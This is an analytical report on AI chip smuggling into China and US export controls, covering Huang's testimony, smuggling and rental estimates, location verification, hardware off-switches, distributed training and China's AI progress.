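In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, 2026, the leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours. In his opening remarks he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China to the best of my knowledge" (The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*, 2026).

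The session was closed, and accounts of what Huang said differ. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a written statement that Huang had admitted that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Huang acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips without specifying that they were Nvidia's. According to the committee's press release, Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, and the committees had not yet released a transcript (CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

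Two days later, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of this". He also mentioned new compliance staff and software for detecting smuggling. His opening statement appears in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

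According to the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company (Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks*). Export controls rely heavily on what sellers know about their customers, so these gaps in his recall are more serious than the dispute over his exact words.

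Meeks also said that the Trump administration had asked Nvidia for a donation to the White House ballroom, and that it approved H200 sales to China within a couple of months of the company's $25 million gift. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but a company whose sales depend on one administration's decisions has a strong reason to please it.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, relying largely on what journalists had learned from the sellers. Their central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

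Epoch AI combines a version of that method with a calculation based on the known cases. It starts from the 282,000 H100 equivalents in its list and discounts them, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that police and journalists have probably detected. Epoch's central guess for that share is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025.

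Epoch assumes the gray market had between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and allows for more uncertainty in 2025. It generally assumes that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives about 700,000. Epoch averages the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on smuggling cases, to get 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central value, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of China's AI compute |
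|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | Not directly comparable |
| ChinaTalk, extending the CNAS figure | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About a sixth, counting rented chips in the total |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third, leaving rented chips out |
| IFP | 2026 | About 900,000 | None reported | About a fifth, counting rented chips in the total |

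The ChinaTalk share uses the total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The IFP value is a fifth of IFP's estimate of China's total, 4.6 million.

Epoch's range supports very different conclusions about the controls. Its figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then have made up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and nearly three fifths at the high end. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody can measure directly. Epoch's text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for it, but a footnote puts the upper limit at 60.

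Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. If the servers behind the $3.2 billion gap had as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the gap may include servers from the Supermicro case. The gap still makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

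More prosecutions would not necessarily mean more smuggling. The number of cases depends on how many investigators BIS and the Justice Department assign, and charges can come long after the shipments. Smugglers who sell through brokers are also easier for reporters to find than a company that supplies itself. The cases are even weaker evidence of deterrence, because a Chinese company that gave up looking for chips leaves no court record. Epoch's smuggling estimate for 2025 is three times the one for 2024, partly because Washington stopped sales of the H20 that year, which made smuggling more profitable. Tighter controls can therefore reduce the total number of chips a country gets while increasing the number it smuggles.

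### Renting chips abroad

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report (Fortune, 2025). The Journal later described a plan for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips that a Malaysian cloud company would own. Nvidia said such arrangements complied with the rules (Particle.news' summary of the Wall Street Journal report).

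IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). That is about 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million a year later, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. IFP published these figures while urging the government to restrict remote access, so the 2027 forecast probably describes what would have happened without the November rule.

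ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, uses a different method and reaches a similar estimate, that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, but the drop came from a new model and doesn't show that Chinese companies were renting less. Rented chips are more important for training, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. It calls the numbers illustrative.

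All these estimates depend on who counts as a Chinese customer and which data centers the researchers can see. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be increasing China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. Some of that rented compute could be in data centers inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover, according to ChinaTalk's reading.

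Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese companies were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could not legally import. Examining the finished models doesn't settle how the companies got the chips. They could have rented them or bought them from smugglers.

A government can do more about rented chips than about smuggled ones. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. American officials know where those sites are and who runs them. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after officials expressed concern and before the new rule existed. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers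 in Southeast Asia, nearly as many chips as China rents in total, by ChinaTalk's count. BIS returned the applications without a decision, and the companies did not install the chips.

How much of the existing chip rental ends depends on enforcement. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. If that customer can show that it uses the chips only to recommend videos, the operator may not need a license.

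### Trafficking in bomb material

Since the 1990s, the IAEA has kept a database of incidents involving nuclear and radioactive material outside regulatory control, based on governments' voluntary reports. It lists more than 4,000 incidents, but the IAEA classes only about 350 as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Most incidents involve items like industrial gauges, medical sources or contaminated scrap metal. Highly enriched uranium appears in about a dozen of the trafficking cases, and plutonium in fewer.

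The quantities are small compared with what a bomb needs. The table lists two of the largest seizures of highly enriched uranium, the largest seizure of plutonium, and two more recent cases.

| Seizure | Material | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg, 1994 | 2.97 kg of uranium at about 90 percent enrichment | 11 percent |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.73 kg of uranium at about 88 percent | 10 percent |
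| Munich airport, 1994 | 363 g of plutonium | 4.5 percent |
| Tbilisi, 2006 | 79.5 g of uranium at about 89 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Tbilisi, 2010 | 18 g of uranium at about 89 percent | 0.06 percent |

All five together come to about a quarter of one significant quantity, while Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips is 880 times the November rule's licensing threshold.

The nuclear record is also incomplete. It includes only what governments found and chose to report, and some sellers claimed that their material was a sample from a larger stock. But a plant's accounts can show that a kilogram of uranium is missing. No agency keeps equivalent accounts for chips, which is why it was a journalist who found the Megaspeed gap, by comparing trade records with a seller's site visits.

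### Losing one percent

One percent of the world's fissile material is more than 1,100 significant quantities. Any one of them might be made into a bomb that destroys a city, so inspectors have to aim for no losses.

One percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100 equivalents. A developer who had all of them in one place could train a leading model, but they are far less useful for that when spread among dozens of sellers and buyers. Losing this many chips would set back a president's effort to keep the United States well ahead of China, but would not defeat it.

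The loss looks larger when measured against the recipient's own supply. The 660,000 chips that Epoch estimates were smuggled made up only about 3 percent of the world's stock, but they added more than half to the compute that China had obtained legally or made itself. Controls can therefore keep 97 percent of the world's chips from being smuggled and still not hold one country back very much.

If the aim is to stop a small group from running a dangerous model that someone has already published, almost any leakage is too much. A few dozen chips might be enough to run it, fewer than one in 400,000 of those sold by the end of 2025. Epoch's list includes a student accused of carrying six chips. No export control could reliably stop shipments that small.

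Unlike stolen uranium, smuggled chips also fall behind newer ones. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a batch that makes up 1 percent of it today will make up 0.4 percent in a year. A country that depends on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling them, and each shipment gives investigators another chance to catch someone.

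## Technical tests: tracking chips, disabling them, and training with fewer of them

Investigators look for smuggled AI chips mostly through sales records, customs data and visits to data centers, which have not shown where Megaspeed's missing chips went. Engineers have proposed locating chips more directly by having a server send a chip a message and time the reply. Some researchers would go further and build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. If either method worked on most chips, a president would have leverage over chips that had already left the country. The value of that leverage also depends on how many chips a developer needs, and that number is falling.

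### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A modern AI chip contains a secret number, called a private key, which the maker stores in it at the factory. The chip uses the key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can forge one without the private key. Proving a chip's identity this way is called attestation.

In a location check, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so the chip's owner can't replay an old reply, and the signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place.

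Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can't be farther away than this:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 200 km. If a server in Singapore gets a reply that fast, the chip is not in China, because the round trip to the nearest Chinese cities, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. But the chip could be in Singapore, in the Malaysian state of Johor or on an Indonesian island. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is well under 200 km from the Chinese border, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which country the chip was in.

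Real signals usually take longer than the formula assumes. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, indirect routes and congestion make delay a less reliable measure of distance. They make a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner on a slow connection might fail the check. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, engineers avoid satellite positioning because an owner could fake the signals and data center walls often block them.

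Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the method would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The highest annual cost is half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but nobody has yet run it on a large scale against owners trying to defeat it.

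### What a location check can miss

A chip can reply only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so the method shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. In most known smuggling cases, the intermediaries sent the servers on without running them. A chip that never replies would still be a warning sign if BIS knew that it existed and who was supposed to have it, which would require a register of chips and owners, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

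The signature is reliable only if the key stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let another machine answer for it. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. An attacker could also take over a landmark server. If the regulator assumes ordinary internet speeds when estimating distance, an unusually fast private line could also make a chip seem closer than it is.

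Inspectors on site can also be deceived. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas, with makers' labels and serial numbers attached, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The IAEA has long worried about the same trick with dummy fuel assemblies.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a third of a company's chips were gone, roughly the share that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, ten requests would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were gone, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance. Owners could cope with the disruption, since data centers already swap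 out failed chips. At one American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 chips a year.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It estimates location from each server's readings and network delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

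Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is about 2 percent of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025, and a smaller share of all those in use. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Some of the 100,000 may be inside the United States, where export controls don't apply, since one early customer was the American cloud company Lambda.

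The requirement will raise the number, but Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that nobody outside Nvidia knows when it starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a cloud company that refuses. It applies to companies that rent out computing, so a shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use might fall outside it. According to Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence, the software can monitor H100-generation chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For H100s and H200s, an auditor would have to rely on weaker evidence of identity.

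Fleet Intelligence also can't show whether a sale should have happened. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful chips, with the Commerce Department's approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). Tracking software would not flag a chip that stayed with an approved buyer.

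Customers may accept the software if it helps them get chips. An American server company with a hub in Malaysia told the trade publication CRN that it would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The executive's control over new sales is then the main reason to accept tracking of chips already sold.

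Nvidia can't use its location-tracking software to shut down a chip. When the company first described the software, it said that the program was read-only and that Nvidia's chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that even if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China with the software, it could only investigate how they got there.

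### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could instead be built to need a license, a short signed message that lets it run for a set time or number of operations. When the license ran out, the chip would slow down or stop. Belfield suggests that if BIS learned a batch had gone to the wrong country, it could let the licenses expire.

James Petrie, a chip security researcher, has designed a circuit for disabling chips. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the block shuts that logic off when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, describe a milder version in which an expired license cuts the chip to 1 percent of its speed.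 There is a commercial precedent for such licensing, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes both designs and rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to being used. The table gives its ratings for the mechanisms that matter most for executive control.

| Mechanism | What an official could learn or do | Rating |
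|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | See who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Inspections of data centers | Count the chips | Usable now |
| Software location checks | See roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Register of chips | See who should have each chip | Near term |
| Meter built into the chip | Count the operations it performs | Needs research, no working prototype |
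| Proof of training | Check how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Stop the chip when its license expires | Needs research |
| Approval by several parties | Block a large training run unless all agree | Speculative, no prototype |

The methods that are ready show who has chips, where they are and how much customers use them. Methods that would measure or stop the computing inside the chip are years away. A partial exception is software that classifies computing work from power use and network traffic. It has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to disguise the work.

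Estimates of how long locks would take vary with the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates of 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop a built-in meter, and another four years before enough chips have one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a separate security processor, sealed with an ordinary AI chip in a case that detects tampering. It might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Fitting it would require the chip owners' cooperation, which smugglers wouldn't give.

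If the total capacity sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a requirement took effect would be 16 percent of it after two years and less than 3 percent after four. A president who wanted to limit the largest training runs could therefore wait until the old chips were too small a share to matter. But the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still have no lock, and a group that needed only a few hundred chips could use those.

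### Who would hold the key

Nvidia currently holds the master key behind the certificates its chips use to sign their measurements, and its servers determine whether a chip passes. Customers can give the results to BIS. Nvidia has opposed going further, arguing in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). Yet the company would not be much of a check on the executive. Global Times reported that Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the government sets policy and that "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully".

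BIS could hold the key itself by making regular license renewal a condition of export, which the 2018 export law would probably allow. This would strengthen its bargaining position abroad. Officials can now threaten only a foreign data center's future supply of chips, but they could then also stop the chips it already has by letting their licenses lapse.

If BIS held the key, the president would in practice control it. Congress could give the key to an independent body, as it did with fissile material in 1946, or require a judge to approve any refusal to renew. None of the main proposals depends on such a law, so their designers have left the question of presidential control mostly open.

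The same key could also work on chips in the United States, because a chipmaker would probably use one design for all its chips. Export law would not let a president withhold licenses from American owners, but a president could claim that power under an emergency order or a new statute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need authorization from the "compute provider" and that can block training while still running finished models. Whoever controlled that setting could stop a company from developing new AI without closing its business.

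Foreign governments would have good reason not to trust an American key. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that existing commercial security designs are mostly inadequate for use between rival states, because chip companies rush products to market and buyers can't judge their security. It also warns that a bloc that designed the license mechanism could hide flaws in it and use them to restrict another bloc's chips.

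Their main remedies are a jointly developed design in which every choice must be justified, or two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, that must agree before the device does anything. They think doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. An arrangement like this would make the locks more acceptable abroad, but the president could probably no longer use them alone.

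### Training one model in several places

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Each chip calculates how the model's weights should change based on its share of the training text. The chips then average these changes and start the next step. The data they exchange is about as large as the model. For a model with 10 billion weights at 32 bits each, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the computing for one step takes ten seconds, chips at two sites joined by that connection would be idle 97 percent of the time.

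In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way around this problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 in the main experiment, before the sites combine their changes. In the example above, the sites would compute for 5,000 seconds and exchange data for 320, so the chips would be idle only about 6 percent of the time. In tests with eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million weights, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training.

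Other developers have since used the method or variants of it on larger models. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 machines across three continents. In 2026 Google DeepMind described Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets a slow or broken site fall behind without stopping the others. The same year a loose group trained Covenant-72B over the internet, and anyone with suitable chips could join.

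| Run | Year | Weights | Where the chips were | Result against a single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2023 | Up to 400 million | Eight groups, in an experiment | Equal quality, 500 times less communication |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines on three continents | 4 to 17 percent of chip time lost |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over such links |
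| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 participants on the internet | Competitive with models trained centrally on similar budgets, by its developers' account |

These models are still small. A standard rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. That is about eight times INTELLECT-1's total, but about a thousandth of Grok 4's. Leading companies also train across several of their own data centers, but over private links much faster than the connections in these experiments.

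Each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model, plus working data several times its size. A model with a trillion weights would need a hundred or more H100s at every site, so nobody could train it this way on scattered home computers. The model's quality also tends to fall as the number of sites grows, because the copies diverge between exchanges.

Distributed training uses slightly more chips than training on a single cluster, but its main effect is to make training harder to detect. Ten sites with 750 H100s each would draw only about a megawatt apiece. Together, at 30 percent of peak speed, they could do 10^26 operations in about a year and a half. Under the November 2026 rule, they would probably count as linked data centers, and a Chinese customer would need a license to use them. But to enforce the rule, officials would have to know that the ten sites were training one model.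 The sites would need to exchange data only occasionally, so there would be little traffic to reveal the connection.

The method also weakens a proposed hardware lock. BIS asked for comments on chips that could exchange data quickly only within a small approved group, so that buyers could run models but not train large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has worked out how slow the links would have to be, and rates such chips as speculative. The speed limit would have to drop as developers get better at training over slow links.

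### How fast the need for chips falls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. It found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year, with an uncertainty range of about twofold to fivefold.

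Higher estimates put the fall at about sixfold a year. In late 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on the data he used.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now improve models a great deal after that stage by training them on worked problems and human feedback, so an estimate that includes this will be higher. Scher used broad scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, and measured how little computing power later developers needed to match a level others had already reached. Later developers know that the level is possible, can read how others reached it and can train on the answers of stronger models. Some also train with the tests in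 mind, which raises scores more than real ability. The 60-fold figure is probably too high for a capability that no test measures, such as a newly discovered dangerous one.

Suppose a capability needs a run on 100,000 H100s today. The number of years until 750 are enough for a run of the same length is the logarithm of 100,000 ÷ 750 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the number of chips needed falls each year. The table also shows how large the leading cluster would be by then if it started at 100,000 and grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new capacity.

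| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 750 H100s are enough | Leading cluster by then, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 5.9 million |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 1.2 million |
| 16-fold | 1.8 | 500,000 |
| 60-fold | 1.2 | 300,000 |

A smaller group could get there sooner by training for longer. If the original run took three months and the group's run took a year, it would need a quarter as many chips. That would shorten the wait from 4.5 years to 3.2 at the threefold rate, and from 2.7 to 2 at the sixfold rate. Its power use would also be much harder to notice, at about one megawatt compared with around 150 for the original run.

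Even 750 chips may not be enough to discover a training method. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and much less for final training runs. A small group would depend on published research or leaks to learn what worked.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way. The weapon dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg today. Eight decades of weapons research by the world's richest governments reduced the amount by perhaps only a third, because a chain reaction dies out when there is too little material. Enrichment plants have become much cheaper to run, but producing a significant quantity from natural uranium still takes about as much separative work as ever. Inspectors can therefore use nearly the same threshold for decades. No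 known physical law sets a minimum amount of computation for AI training that is anywhere near current levels.

### Do the owners of the most chips stay ahead?

Supporters of chip controls can answer that better methods help everyone, including whoever has the most chips, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training takes less compute, more developers can reach a given level of capability, but the largest developers use the same improvements to reach new levels, usually before anyone else. In the table's sixfold case, the leading cluster starts out 133 times as large as the small group's and ends up about 1,600 times as large.

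The leaders may gain even more than this. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, above all the transformer design behind today's language models. Developers with few chips would get less from such methods.

This reply works well for rivalry between states. If the United States wants its companies to have better models than China's, a fall in the computing needed for last year's capabilities does little damage, provided the leaders' advantage in chips lasts. The reply is much weaker for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A group that can design a pathogen with its model doesn't need the best one, and having a better model doesn't by itself make a government safe. Pilz and colleagues accept this, and say that governments should use the time before such a capability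 spreads to prepare defenses. At the rates in the table, they would have between one and five years from the first large run, and less if someone publishes or steals the original model's weights.

Regulators could also keep lowering the limit. To cover the same capability each year at the threefold rate, BIS would have to cut it from 750 H100s to 250 after one year and about 80 after two. At the sixfold rate, the limit would be about 20 H100s after two years, fewer than three eight-chip servers hold, and the rule would reach university departments, hospitals and small companies.

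## Observed effects: what chip denial has done to China's AI and to US bargaining

If developers need fewer chips each year, American export controls should slow China's AI less than officials hoped. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of results to check this against. But nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed if China had been able to buy freely from Nvidia.

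The United States also kept changing the restrictions. Chinese companies could legally buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips for about a year after the first rule, and the much weaker H20 until April 2025. Some smuggled stronger chips or rented them abroad. Meanwhile, training methods improved everywhere, and China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022. The evidence is therefore enough to tell whether Chinese developers are short of chips and how far behind they are, but not how much of the gap the controls caused.

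### China's share of the world's compute

By Epoch AI's count, China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. That count starts in the year the controls began, so Nvidia's sales are a rough substitute for comparing China's share before and after. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had consistently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips to China, about 2 percent of its total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

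The change is much smaller in dollars. A fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue in late 2023 was about $3 billion a quarter. Chinese companies were legally buying a little less than before, while customers elsewhere were buying several times more.

Nvidia's revenue from China leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The Institute for Progress includes both in its estimate that China will have 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026. All makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026. On those figures, China would have at most 11 percent of the total, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

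### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so these figures are a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States.

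Some assessments are more favorable to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief from the research institute Stanford HAI, concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a chart from the same institute, based on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, in which Chinese open models almost reach the level of the leading closed ones by the end of 2025.

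All these gaps are smaller than one would expect from the difference in chips. By the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100 equivalents. Chinese companies had about 2.8 million, a fifth as many, by ChinaTalk's count, which includes rented chips. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, as Sastry and colleagues found, a fivefold shortfall equals a lag of about 14 months (6 × log₂ 5). The measured gap is a third to a half of that.

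Several things could explain the difference. A country with a fifth of the chips can still match a leader's training run if it concentrates them, and American companies use many of theirs for other work. Followers can also learn from the leaders' models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese startups train on their models' answers, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Tests cover only released models, and they don't measure how many customers a developer can serve, which is where a chip shortage would hurt most.

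### What Chinese companies say, and what they pay

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models partly because it was trained with less computing power. In November 2026 Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

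These executives have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses their products' shortcomings and strengthens the case against the rules. Prices are better evidence of a shortage, because buyers don't pay extra for something that isn't scarce. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

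The Blackwell chips that a Malaysian company planned to install for ByteDance would have cost roughly $70,000 each, by a calculation in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). Eight of them would cost about $560,000. If the mainland servers hold eight chips each, Chinese buyers faced prices more than five times as high for chips installed in China. The mainland prices come from one unnamed person. A worldwide shortage may explain part of their yearly rise, but it can't explain why the same chips cost so much more in Shanghai than in Johor.

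Large companies are also buying weaker hardware that American rules allow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Traces of Blackwell chips

Will DePue and his research group, UnemploymentLabs, base their claim about Blackwell chips on six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. The quality of some of the best Chinese models may therefore be due to chips that the United States bars from China, though the companies could have rented those chips abroad.

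Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. These depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how many processor cores the chip has, because the chip divides the work among them. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Some of the starting numbers survive training almost unchanged, so the group could search for the seed and core count that reproduced them.

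DePue tested about 6 trillion combinations, according to *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha. For one DeepSeek model, a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them. The method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

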